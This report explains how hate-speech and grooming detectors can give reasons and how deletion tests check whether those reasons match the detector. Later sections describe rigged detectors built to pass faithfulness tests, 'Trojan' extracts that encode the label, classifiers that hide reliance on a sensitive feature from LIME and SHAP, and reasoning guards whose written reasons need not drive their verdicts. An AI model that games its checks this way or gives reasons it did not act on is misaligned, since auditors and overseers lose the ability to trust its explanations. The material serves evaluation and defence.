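Computation rarely decides the choice of method if the platform explains only its flags. The platform in the earlier example scores 10 million messages a day and flags 10,090. If every flagged message had 14 words, LIME with 5,000 copies per message would add about 50 million runs of the detector a day, exact Shapley values would add 165 million, and partition SHAP would add only 2 million. Integrated gradients with 300 steps would need 3 million gradient computations, each requiring somewhat more computing than an ordinary run. Access limits the choice more, because a buyer who receives only scores can't use integrated gradients or look for concepts inside the detector.

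| Method | Access needed | Cost | Question answered | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores or labels for edited texts | One run per copy, often thousands | Which words matter near this message? | Results vary with the random copies and the weighting |
| SHAP | Scores for edited texts | $2^M$ runs for $M$ words if exact; about $M^2$ for Partition SHAP | How much does each word add, averaged over all orders? | Hides interactions; depends on how the software blanks out words |
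| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | 20 to 300 gradient computations | How much does each word add on the way from a blank baseline? | Hides interactions; the baseline isn't a real text |
| Attention weights | The model's internal values | Almost nothing beyond the original run | Which words did a layer weight most? | Large weights need not mean influence on the score |
| Counterfactual | Scores or labels for edited texts | $M$ runs for one-word deletions; more for rewording | What is the smallest edit that removes the flag? | Several edits may work, and the edited text may still be hateful |
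| Concept direction (TCAV) | The model's inner layers | Collecting examples, then one gradient per text | Does this idea raise scores in general? | Only compares detectors; someone must choose the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | The model's inner layers | Training the autoencoder, then one run per text | Which learned features are active in this text? | Labels can be wrong, and an active feature may not affect the score |

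## Detectors built to give reasons

Word scores and counterfactuals explain a detector that returns only a label or a score. A platform or police force that is choosing a new detector can instead look for one that also gives a reason. These detectors follow four main designs. One learns to focus on words that people marked as evidence, another picks out a passage and classifies only that, a third fills in the terms of a written policy, and a fourth writes an argument before its verdict. The designs differ most in what connects the reason to the verdict, and in two of them the connection is weak.

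### Learning from words that people marked

People who label posts for training can also mark the words that justify each label. Training can then penalise the classifier both for wrong labels and for word scores that differ from the human marks. This is meant to stop the classifier from relying on incidental words such as "Friday" in the Marcus message.

Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, tried this on HateXplain, a collection of about 19,000 English posts with human-marked rationales. They also used about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. For each harmful post, training minimised

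$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i r_i \log\frac{r_i}{e_i},$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, $r_i$ is word $i$'s share of the human marks, $e_i$ is its share of the classifier's word scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters. Suppose people marked "immigrants" and "parasites" in "immigrants are parasites", so that each has a share of 0.5. If the classifier gives the three words 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the sum is 0.92. If it gives them 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, the sum falls to 0.11.

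The best overall results came from using attention weights as the word scores. F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.84 in English and from 0.83 to 0.85 in Hinglish. Those gains are small, given that Kennedy and colleagues saw the F1 of an ordinary hate-speech detector vary by about three points between training runs. The attention weights still differed a lot from the human marks. In English, the two overlapped on at most 38% of the words that either had picked out, and in Hinglish on 12%. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the training improved both plausibility and faithfulness, but they give no explanation scores for the classifier trained without the marks, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

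*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control. The researchers trained some models to attend to human-marked words and others to the same number of randomly chosen words, and the random words often helped just as much. They suspect that both kinds of training add noise, which stops a model from memorising a small training set. They also computed SHAP scores, which did not follow the changes in attention. By this measure, the models attended more to the human-marked words but did not base their decisions on them any more than before.

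Human marks did help against strong false cues. The researchers took 500 film reviews and altered the punctuation in up to three quarters of them, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. Models trained on human marks relied less on the punctuation than models trained on random words. The punctuation cue resembles the "Friday" problem, and reducing reliance on such cues is probably the best reason to train a detector on human marks.

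This training can hide from reviewers which words drive the score, though. With an ordinary detector, a highlight on "Friday" warns the reviewer that the score depends on that word. After training on human marks, the attention may fall on "He knows what he did" while "Friday" still drives the score, so the reviewer gets no warning. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, found that human judges preferred explanations from classifiers trained with human rationales, but people would prefer them whether or not they were faithful. A platform that uses this design should take its highlights from SHAP or from deleting words, because the training pushes the attention weights to match human marks.

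### Classifying from an extract

A stricter design splits the detector in two. A selector reads the whole message and picks out a few words or sentences, and a classifier then sees only those. *This Reads Like That* (2023) traces the approach to work by Lei and colleagues in 2016. Training typically needs only labelled messages and minimises

$$\ell\bigl(y, f(x_m)\bigr) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $m$ is the set of selected words, $x_m$ is the message reduced to those words, $f$ is the classifier, and $\ell$ is the penalty if its answer differs from the correct label $y$. The second term keeps the extract short. The classifier has to process the extract from scratch. If it reused numbers that an encoder had computed from the whole message, each word would carry traces of all the others.

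The Dutch police have supported research on this kind of explanation. Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI*, which describes research with the police, explains that police decisions must rest on findings and supporting facts. *Machine-annotated Rationales* (2021), from the same collaboration, presents a neural network that finds the rationale as it makes the prediction and needs no human-marked examples. The master's thesis that preceded it, Herrewijnen's *Machine-annotated rationales* (2020), proposed four ways to find faithful rationales but reported a trade-off between faithfulness and how well users could interpret them. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, developed a method that learns to select whole sentences, which may be easier to read than scattered words, using only the task's labels.

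By design, the final classifier receives only the extract, so if the sender's name isn't in the extract, the classifier can't have used it. But the selector processes the whole message, including the name, and the extract doesn't show why the selector picked those words.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* illustrates the danger with an invented film review. The selector chooses the label "negative" because the review mentions Iran, then passes the word "disappointed" to the classifier. Because the selector picks that word after choosing the label, the word predicts the label as well as "Iran" does, and the classifier returns "negative". With the Marcus message, the selector could choose its label because of "Friday" and pass on "He knows what he did". The classifier would really have relied on that sentence, and a reviewer would find it convincing, but "Friday"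 would have determined the verdict.

An extract can also work as a code, which *This Reads Like That* calls a "Trojan explanation". If the selector passed on a comma for every threat and a full stop for everything else, the classifier could label every message correctly from punctuation alone. A simple check for both problems is to delete words outside the extract and rerun the whole detector. If the verdict changes, the extract wasn't the full explanation.

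Jacovi and Goldberg proposed the reverse order, in which the model classifies the full message first and the software then adds words to the extract until the extract alone produces the same verdict. The invented detector in the previous example gave "immigrants" 0.35, "parasites" 0.45 and both words together 0.95, so the extract would need both to pass the threshold of 0.80. The method proves that the extract is enough for the verdict, though another extract might have been enough too.

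### Filling in the terms of a policy

A classifier that learns only from labelled posts has to infer the rule behind the labels. Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022), in *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, give the example of "Artists are parasites". It looks much like "Immigrants are parasites", but a typical hate-speech policy protects people from attacks based on immigration status, not profession, so the post about artists is insulting but isn't hate speech.

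Their detector treats each rule in the policy as a form with blanks, called slots. The rule against dehumanisation has slots for a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. A language model called BART first predicts which slots a post fills and then fills them with words from the post. A fixed rule then labels the post hateful if it fills every slot of at least one policy rule and its author doesn't reject the hateful message. "Artists are parasites" has a target and a comparison but no protected characteristic, so it isn't labelled hateful.

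To train the detector, Calabrese and colleagues paid crowdworkers to mark the slots in 3,535 English posts, of which 900 were not hateful. The posts in this dataset, PLEAD, are harder to classify than ordinary social media posts because people wrote them to fool an earlier detector, and most of the non-hateful ones either lack just one slot or quote hate to reject it.

The detector's F1 of 53% measures how well the whole filled-in form matched the human version, which is a demanding test. Even people scored only 62% against one another on the harmless posts, where the detector scored 36%. On the simpler question of whether a post was hateful, the detector's F1 was 75%. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier reached about 80% on the same dataset, so filling in the forms lowered F1 by about five points.

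However, a buyer can't tell from RoBERTa's 80% how much its behavior can vary between training runs. The researchers trained it five times, changing only the random starting point. Two of the resulting classifiers had the same F1 of 81%, but on a separate test of positive sentences about protected groups, one got 63% right and the other 23%.

The slots alone determine the verdict, so a moderator who corrects a slot can immediately see whether the verdict changes. The slots themselves come from a neural network and can be wrong for reasons nobody can see. For a post about keeping foxes away from pets' food, the detector sometimes gave the target as "apes". In another post, it replaced "couples" with "women". Calabrese and colleagues blame stereotypes in the training posts. Software could catch both errors by checking that the words in each slot occur in the post. Missing slots are harder to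 catch. The detector also struggled with posts that quote hate to reject it. Calabrese and others later tested similar structured explanations in an experiment with Snapchat moderators.

### Marking the strategies of a groomer

*Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach to grooming, but uses 11 communication strategies from forensic psychology in place of policy rules. These include building rapport, testing boundaries and managing risk by insisting on secrecy. Two of the researchers spent more than 600 hours labelling 6,771 messages that offenders sent in 24 chats. The model, a version of RoBERTa, takes a message and a sentence such as "This message is an example of control" and predicts whether they match.

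No rule combines the strategies into a verdict of grooming, so an investigator would get a labelled timeline and have to judge it. The accuracy of the labels varies. F1 was 0.87 for ordinary conversation, which makes up most of the messages, about 0.6 for rapport, sexual topics and testing boundaries, and only 0.28 for challenging the child. Context helped a great deal with some strategies. When the model also read the four preceding messages, the share of boundary-testing messages it found rose from 31% to 76%.

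The researchers also had software pick out the passages that best illustrated each strategy, which an expert then accepted or rejected. About 94% of the strategies identified this way were correct, but the process found only 52% of the strategies in the original labels when the expert saw one passage per strategy, and 63% with three. An investigator could rely on the strategies such a timeline includes but couldn't assume that a missing strategy wasn't used.

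The chats came from Perverted Justice, a watchdog group whose adult volunteers posed as children online. The offenders were real and, according to the group, courts later convicted them. They believed they were talking to a child, so their messages are fairly good evidence of how such offenders behave. The decoys' messages are much weaker evidence of how children respond, because a decoy wants the offender to keep talking. Critics have argued that some volunteers' persistence amounted to entrapment. A real child may refuse or stop replying. Cook and colleagues cite research in which offenders used threats to overcome refusals, a tactic that decoy chats probably underrepresent.

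The chats also date from 2003 to 2016 and took place on services such as MySpace. A more serious problem for a platform is that every chat involved an offender, so the test can't measure how often the model would find "rapport" and "control" in an innocent chat between a girl and her swimming coach. Innocent chats vastly outnumber grooming chats. Cook and colleagues conclude that the technology isn't ready to detect grooming reliably in the real world. Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced online grooming detection employing context determination and message-level analysis*, tested a newer method across several datasets, but it still relied on "honeypot" children.

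### Writing the reason before the verdict

A reasoning guard gives its reasoning in ordinary sentences. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built one, *GuardReasoner*, that classifies people's requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, so its scores may not carry over to threats on social media. For each of about 127,000 labelled examples, they gave the correct label to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and had it write reasoning that leads to that label. They then trained the guard to produce both the reasoning and the verdict.

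In the next stage, the researchers ran the guard several times on each example and kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They trained it to prefer its correct answers, with their reasoning, and gave more weight to the examples it got wrong more often. Neither stage checks whether the reasoning determined the verdict. GPT-4o had the answer before it wrote the reasoning, and the later training rewards any reasoning that precedes a correct verdict.

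The largest version's average F1 was 84%. The same base model scored 67% when trained on the same examples without the reasoning, but 79% when trained without reasoning on just one of the four source datasets. Mixing the datasets therefore seems to have lowered the comparison model's score, and the benefit of reasoning was probably nearer five points than 17. With reasoning, the guard generated about 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query instead of 17. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guards that reason also need less training data, and that shortening the reasoning or making it optional can preserve their performance.

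Liu, Gao and colleagues also asked three people to re-examine the guard's apparent errors with its explanations available. After they corrected the labels, the guard's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81% to 90%. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the three people reviewed only cases that had counted against the guard, so its score could hardly have fallen. They also saw the guard's argument before they decided, which may have swayed them. A complaint handler who reads a guard's reasoning before the user's post could be swayed in the same way.

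Writing a reason first doesn't always improve accuracy. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied hateful memes, which combine an image with text. On a standard set of memes, a model had an F1 of 75.0 when it answered directly and 74.5 when it explained first. The researchers then trained the model in roughly the way companies train moderators. It learned specific labels, such as the type of attack, with a policy manual in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train it first on the specific labels and then on deciding whether a meme was hateful. F1 rose to 81.1, slightly above the 80.2 of the best system that answered directly.

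Part of the reward depended on how certain the verdict was once the model had written its explanation. For a meme $x$, an explanation $e$ and possible verdicts $d$, the uncertainty is

$$H = -\sum_d p(d \mid e, x)\,\log p(d \mid e, x).$$

If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.99, the uncertainty $H$ is about 0.06, and at 0.60 it is 0.67. The training rewarded low uncertainty when the verdict was correct and penalised it when the verdict was wrong. People rated the finished model's explanations 2.2 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.6 for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That gain reflects all the changes to the training, not only this reward. The reward doesn't make the explanations faithful, because the probability depends on the meme as well as the explanation. A model whose verdict depended entirely on the image would earn the same reward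 with an irrelevant explanation.

### Giving the guard the policy

Platforms change their rules faster than they can collect new labelled examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download and run. The operator gives the model a written policy and a message in the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning followed by a verdict. The operator can change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the models may be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

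The model may still cite rule 4.2 against the Marcus message when the rule had no effect on its verdict. An operator can partly check this by rewriting the rule to allow vague threats. If the verdict stays the same, the rule probably wasn't the reason for it.

Platforms publish little about which of these designs they run. Roblox has released Roblox Guard 1.0, which *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes as a model that returns labels without reasoning first. The mixture Wisniak expected, of language models and classifiers that need little compute, still seems the most likely arrangement, since generating 260 tokens of reasoning for every message would be too expensive for most platforms.

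### Deciding silently and explaining on request

RealGuard, built by Liu, Li and colleagues, avoids most of that delay by writing an explanation only when someone asks for one. Training starts from GuardReasoner and removes the written reasoning in stages. The model instead feeds lists of internal numbers, called latent states, back into itself a few times before giving a verdict. A separate, smaller language model reads the message and the latent states and writes the explanation. The largest version of RealGuard took 57 milliseconds per decision, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner, and its average F1 was about one point higher. Writing an explanation took another 245 milliseconds.

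Another language model judged 88% of these explanations acceptable. The figure was 84% for an explainer trained with only the message and 59% for one with only the guard's latent states. Most of the quality therefore comes from reading the message and arguing for a verdict, which any capable model could do without access to the guard. The explainer also learned from shortened versions of reasoning that GPT-4o had written for the correct labels, and that reasoning does not describe what happened inside RealGuard.

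Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations aren't necessarily faithful, and give an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision. The explanations could still help a reviewer who needs a quick argument to check against the message. But they would be a poor basis for the statement of reasons that EU law requires after a fully automated removal, because the platform has to state what it relied on.

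### One post through all four designs

Suppose a user writes, "My uncle says immigrants are parasites. He's wrong." The post rejects hate, but imagine each detector wrongly flags it. The outputs below are invented.

| Design | Learns from | Output | What is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human marks | Labels and marked words | 0.93, with "immigrants" and "parasites" highlighted | Nothing about the cause; training pushed the highlights towards human ones |
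| Extract, then classify | Labels, with a penalty for long extracts | 0.97, from "immigrants are parasites" | The final classifier saw only those three words |
| Policy form | Posts with marked slots | Target: immigrants. Protected characteristic: immigration status. Comparison: parasites. Author's rejection: none. Verdict: dehumanisation | The verdict follows from the slots |
| Reasoning guard | Labels and another model's reasoning | "The post compares immigrants to parasites, which dehumanises a protected group. Harmful." | The model wrote this before the verdict; with RealGuard, a second model wrote it afterwards |

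A moderator can quickly find the mistake in the policy form, because the slot for the author's rejection is empty when it should contain "He's wrong". Filling it in reverses the verdict. The extract is nearly as helpful, because it omits "He's wrong" and so shows that the classifier never received it. The highlighted words are the ones most people would mark, but they don't show whether the detector used the last sentence. The guard's argument doesn't mention that sentence either, though the sentence may still have had an effect. The argument also reads well, so a hurried moderator may accept it.

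### Should high-stakes detectors be interpretable?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because then it would be the model itself. She also argued that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, a study of machine learning in law, supports part of her case. It found that highly accurate systems had failed to learn all the conditions that should decide a case, and that neither SHAP nor LIME could fully expose the gaps.

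Rudin's evidence on accuracy came mostly from data in which each column already means something, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier convictions, and a message has no such columns. A list of words with fixed weights would be fully interpretable, but it would give "immigrants are parasites" and "parasites are immigrants" the same score. None of the four designs meets her standard. The policy form comes closest because its rule is readable, but an opaque network fills in the rule's slots.

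The form's five-point loss in F1 is the clearest available estimate of how much performance detectors lose by giving reasons, but it comes from one small set of deliberately difficult posts. On the platform with 100 harmful messages a day, a loss of that size could mean five more people whom nobody warns. The form was also no more robust to misleading words added to posts, scoring 46% on a test where the five RoBERTa classifiers averaged 49%. The reasoning guards don't show that readable reasons improve accuracy either, since RealGuard did slightly better than GuardReasoner without writing any.

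For screening 10 million messages, this evidence favours the most accurate detector a platform can afford, even if it is opaque, because a missed threat never reaches a person who could correct the error. The case for the policy form is much stronger at the next step, when someone has to decide on one of the 10,090 flags. A platform could run every flag through the form and act only if the form's rule is satisfied. The slots would then be part of the grounds for the decision, and a moderator could correct them. The platform would still need to send human reviewers a sample of the flags that the form rejects, because some will be real threats with an empty slot.

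## Testing whether word-level explanations match the detector

LIME and SHAP can highlight different words in the same message, and a moderator can't tell from reading the message which words drove the score. An engineer can check by deleting the highlighted words and running the detector again, which is now the usual way to measure faithfulness. This test needs little computing, but the detector's maker can rig it.

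### Deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as part of a benchmark of seven datasets (film reviews, medical trials and others, but no hate speech). To test one explanation, an engineer:

1. runs the detector on the whole text $x$ and records the score $f(x)$
2. takes the words that the explanation ranks highest as the rationale $r$
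3. deletes the rationale and runs the detector on what remains, $x \setminus r$
4. runs the detector on the rationale alone

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

If an explanation picks out the words that caused the detector's score, removing those words should lower the score considerably (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should lower it very little (low sufficiency).

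The invented detector gave "immigrants are parasites" 0.95, "immigrants" alone 0.35 and "parasites" alone 0.45. If an explanation marks only "parasites", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The comprehensiveness result is good because deleting the word takes the post far below the threshold of 0.80, but the sufficiency result is bad because "parasites" alone wouldn't cause a flag. These results are consistent, since this detector flags the post only when it has both a target and an insult, and the explanation marks only the insult.

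In the Marcus message, deleting "Friday" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.71, while deleting "He knows what he did" gives 0.01. An engineer could therefore reject a highlight on that sentence after a single run, however convincing it looked. Reading the two tests together gives more information than either one:

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The marked words account for the score by themselves |
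| High | High | The marked words work only with others, as "parasites" needs a target |
| Low | Low | The marked words are enough, but so are others, as in a post with three slurs |
| Low | High | The marked words had little to do with the score |

The tests also recover the interaction that word scores hide. Writing $\varnothing$ for the blank text,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency} = \bigl[f(x) - f(\varnothing)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x) - f(r) - f(x \setminus r) + f(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

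The first bracket is the total rise in the score, and the second is the interaction between the rationale and the rest of the text. For the invented detector, 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.90 + 0.20. The "combining" detector has the same word scores but gets 0.90 and 0.80, so the deletion tests can distinguish the two.

An explanation that marks the entire text gets a perfect sufficiency of zero and the highest possible comprehensiveness, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of marked words. DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. On the 14-word Marcus message, the first two percentages come to less than one word, so the result depends on how the software rounds. Other researchers delete exactly five words, or delete from 10% to 100% of the text in steps of 10%. A vendor's comprehensiveness of 0.45 therefore can't be compared with a rival's 0.30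 unless both used the same word counts or percentages on the same texts.

### Random words and repeated runs

Deleting any word from a short post can damage it, so the engineer also needs to know how far the score falls when the words are chosen at random. For one random word in "immigrants are parasites", the average comprehensiveness is 0.37 and the average sufficiency is 0.67. Marking "parasites" does better on both tests, and its comprehensiveness of 0.60 is 0.23 above the random average.

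ERASER compared explanation methods with a baseline of randomly chosen words. On film reviews, LIME beat the baseline, with a comprehensiveness of 0.19 against 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.09 against 0.33 (lower is better for sufficiency). When the task was checking claims against source texts, the words picked by attention weights mattered about as much to the model as random ones, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122 for both. On film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked, but LIME's words had more effect on the model.

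A stability check can find a different fault. Because LIME deletes words at random, the engineer runs it ten times on one message and counts how often the same words rank highest. The engineer then makes a trivial edit, such as changing "I'll" to "I will", and compares the scores and highlights. If the score hardly changes but the highlight moves from "Friday" to "gym", a reviewer shouldn't rely on either highlight. If the score changes sharply too, the fault is in the detector, and the new highlight may be accurate. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) used a harsher version called sensitivity, which searches for the small change that alters the explanation most. Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, since software that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable.

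These checks add little computation to an explanation. Running two tests at five lengths, then repeating them with ten random choices of words, takes about 110 runs of the detector per flag. The platform with 10,090 flags a day would need 1.1 million runs for the checks, compared with about 50 million to produce the LIME explanations.

### Early results on hate speech

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, applied the tests to hate speech. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For the hateful and offensive posts, workers also marked the words that justified the label, usually five or six. Agreement on the labels was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 919 posts, all three workers chose different labels.

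The researchers trained several detectors on these posts, using the human marks as an extra training signal for some detectors, and tested the top five words from each explanation. The table shows some of the results. "Match" is the F1 between the explanation's words and the human marks.

| Detector | Explanation | Accuracy | Match | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Attention | 69.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
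| BERT | LIME | 69.0% | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| BERT trained on marks | Attention | 69.8% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT trained on marks | LIME | 69.8% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LSTM trained on marks | Attention | 62.9% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| LSTM | LIME | 59.5% | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.05 |

No detector did best on accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness together. An LSTM's highlights matched the human marks best, so a platform that chose its detector by how sensible the highlights looked would have picked it. But the LSTM was about seven percentage points less accurate than the best BERT, and its explanations scored among the lowest on comprehensiveness. The most accurate detector had the best comprehensiveness when explained with LIME, but its highlights matched the human marks less well than those of ordinary BERT.

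The two rows for BERT trained on marks describe the same detector explained by different methods. Sufficiency is 0.16 with attention and 0.00 with LIME. A vendor can therefore say only that a particular method explains a detector more or less faithfully, not that the detector itself "is faithful". The plain LSTM's negative sufficiency means it was more confident in its label when given only the five words than when given the whole post. Mathew and colleagues also found that training the detectors more strongly to match the human marks improved sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness, so a buyer who sees only one of the two scores can be misled.

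The study's scores are hard to interpret for two reasons. The results don't include a random-word baseline, so it is unclear how much of a 0.45 fall comes from deleting any five words out of about 23. The researchers also found the posts by searching for terms on a list, and just three slurs appear in 30% of the hateful ones. Deletion tests work best on such posts, so the results provide little evidence about implied hate, where the harm doesn't come from any single word.

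*ferret*, later open-source software by Attanasio and colleagues, compares more explanation methods. It runs both deletion tests and a third, which deletes one word at a time and checks whether the falls in the score rank the words in the same order as the explanation. These tests can settle the earlier disagreement over "Great movie for a great nap!", where SHAP and LIME gave "great" scores of opposite sign. An engineer should believe SHAP here, because its explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.01 and 0.53 for LIME's.

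The same sentence shows that the tests can conflict. A variant of integrated gradients had the best result on the third test but the worst possible sufficiency, 1.00. It had given every word a negative score, and ferret deletes only words with positive scores, so ferret had nothing to delete. On hateful posts from HateXplain, SHAP was again the most faithful method overall, and a simple gradient method was the most plausible. However, this comparison was a demonstration of the software and used only ten posts, which is too few to rank the methods.

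Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* that only two methods gave faithful explanations that also matched human expectations. Böck and colleagues identify these as SHAP and a method that masks a word while varying the words around it. Attanasio and colleagues found that explanations from gradients and attention were inconsistent, and considered their value for hate-speech detection questionable.

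Böck and colleagues trained BERT to recognise counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate, then tested three explanation methods by deleting each of the four words or word pieces that a method ranked highest. LIME came first, but this result is less encouraging than it sounds because the median change in BERT's score was about zero for all three methods. LIME did best mainly because its deletions lowered the score more clearly, especially in the smaller dataset, which had only 55 usable texts. With the other two methods, deleting a supposedly important word sometimes raised the score.

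Böck and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small changes. A comment with several swear words is still offensive after one is deleted, which is the low-and-low case in the earlier table. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces, and deleting one piece may leave enough of an insult for the detector to recognise. A buyer should therefore ask for tests that delete whole words, several at a time.

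### Broken sentences and rigged detectors

Deleting "parasites" from "immigrants are parasites" leaves a sentence fragment. A detector trained on complete posts has few if any such fragments in its training data, so its score may reflect the broken sentence as much as the loss of "parasites". The random-word baseline helps a little, because random deletions break sentences too, but it doesn't remove the problem.

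Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers trained a second model to recognise whether a text was complete, a rationale on its own, or the remainder after someone had deleted the rationale. They placed it in front of an ordinary classifier:

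- A complete text went to the classifier as usual.
- For a rationale on its own, the system returned full confidence in the original label.
- For the remainder, the system returned no confidence in that label.

Applying this to the invented detector would not change how it treats any real post, so the flag on "immigrants are parasites" would stay at 0.95. But with "parasites" as the rationale, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.95 and sufficiency would improve from 0.50 to −0.05.

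In the experiments, the predictions on complete texts didn't change, and the explanations usually didn't either. The comprehensiveness of attention weights on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. For integrated gradients on a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.03 to 0.73. Even for randomly highlighted words in the film reviews, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the original classifier. Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 on average for the film reviews, because the original classifier was already 86% confident when given only the rationales.

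This matters even if the vendor doesn't intend fraud. If a contract sets a minimum comprehensiveness score, engineers will try changes until the score rises, and some of those changes may affect only how the detector handles fragments.

The same weakness lets someone falsify the explanations. LIME and some versions of SHAP explain a detector by running it on altered copies of a text, many of which are also broken. As Hsia and colleagues recount, Slack and others built a classifier whose reliance on a sensitive feature doesn't show up in either method's explanations. A hate-speech detector built this way could flag complete posts because they mention Muslims but score the broken copies only by their swear words, so the explanations would highlight the swear words. Other researchers have manipulated explanations based on attention and gradients, so avoiding LIME and SHAP doesn't remove the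 danger.

Word-level explanations also have limits when the detector isn't built to deceive. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim studied methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties: the word scores add up to the total rise in the model's output from the baseline, and when two models are added together, each word's score is the sum of its scores for the two models. They proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves near a given input.

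For example, suppose a detector's only input is one word, and its score is 0.05 without the word and 0.95 with it. Contributions must add up to the rise in score, so the word's contribution is 0.90, whether the detector would score a milder synonym at 0.10 or at 0.99. A user therefore can't learn from that number how to rephrase a post. The theorem shows that the mathematical properties of word scores don't guarantee an answer to this question, though the scores may still be useful for some detectors or other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it, which here means trying the synonym.

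### Are the deletion tests still worth running?

A year before the Goodhart study, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had compared six tests of faithfulness. The researchers took texts from two sets of film reviews and one of news articles. They paired a real explanation of each prediction with one that gave every word a random score, then counted how often each test gave the real explanation the better result. These are the averages for two types of classifier:

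| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Does the score rise steadily as more important words return? | 73% | 75% |
| What share of words must go before the label changes? | 68% | 64% |
| Does deleting more important words lower the score more? | 67% | 71% |
| Does deleting the top word change the label? | 8% | 10% |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the best averages and needed at most five runs each. The third test was nearly as good but needed one run per word, or 193 for an average review in the longer of the two film sets. The last test did badly because deleting a single word rarely changes a label, so most real and random explanations tie. A police force that receives only "harmful" or "harmless" from its vendor can use only the weaker tests, so it has good reason to require scores in the contract.

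These results probably make the deletion tests look somewhat better than they are, because about a third of the real explanations came from methods that also work by deleting words. None of the texts was hate speech. Even so, Chan and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hsia and colleagues. The tests can separate real explanations from random ones unless someone has built the detector to pass them.

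With a success rate of about 75%, a random explanation still has roughly a one-in-four chance of doing at least as well as a real one on any single message. Over 400 flags, a real method should win about 300 comparisons against random explanations, while a useless one would win about 200, give or take 20, so the two are easy to tell apart. Deletion tests are therefore much better for choosing an explanation method than for certifying the highlights on one person's message.

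Researchers have proposed several fixes for the problem of broken sentences. One is to retrain the detector on texts that lack the important words. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained detector is not the one that needed explaining. Another is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, so that fragments are no longer new to the detector. This is reasonable for a platform that builds its own detector, but someone who buys a finished one can't do it.

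Dhaini and colleagues used "soft" versions, which leave every word in place but blank out part of its embedding according to the word's importance. They cite evidence that these versions measure faithfulness more accurately. But a partly blanked word isn't real text either, and the method requires access to the detector's internals.

Some detectors pass an extract of the text to a classifier, and the extract may merely encode the label. Other researchers had proposed EVAL-X, a separate model trained on randomly masked texts, to catch such extracts. Hsia and colleagues got optimal scores from EVAL-X using two simple ways of encoding the label in the extract.

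A buyer can partly avoid both fragments and rigging by replacing words instead of deleting them. "Immigrants are neighbours" is a normal sentence, so a detector that treats fragments differently is unlikely to treat it as one. But the choice of replacement affects the result, so the engineer should try several.

### Highlights as evidence of bias

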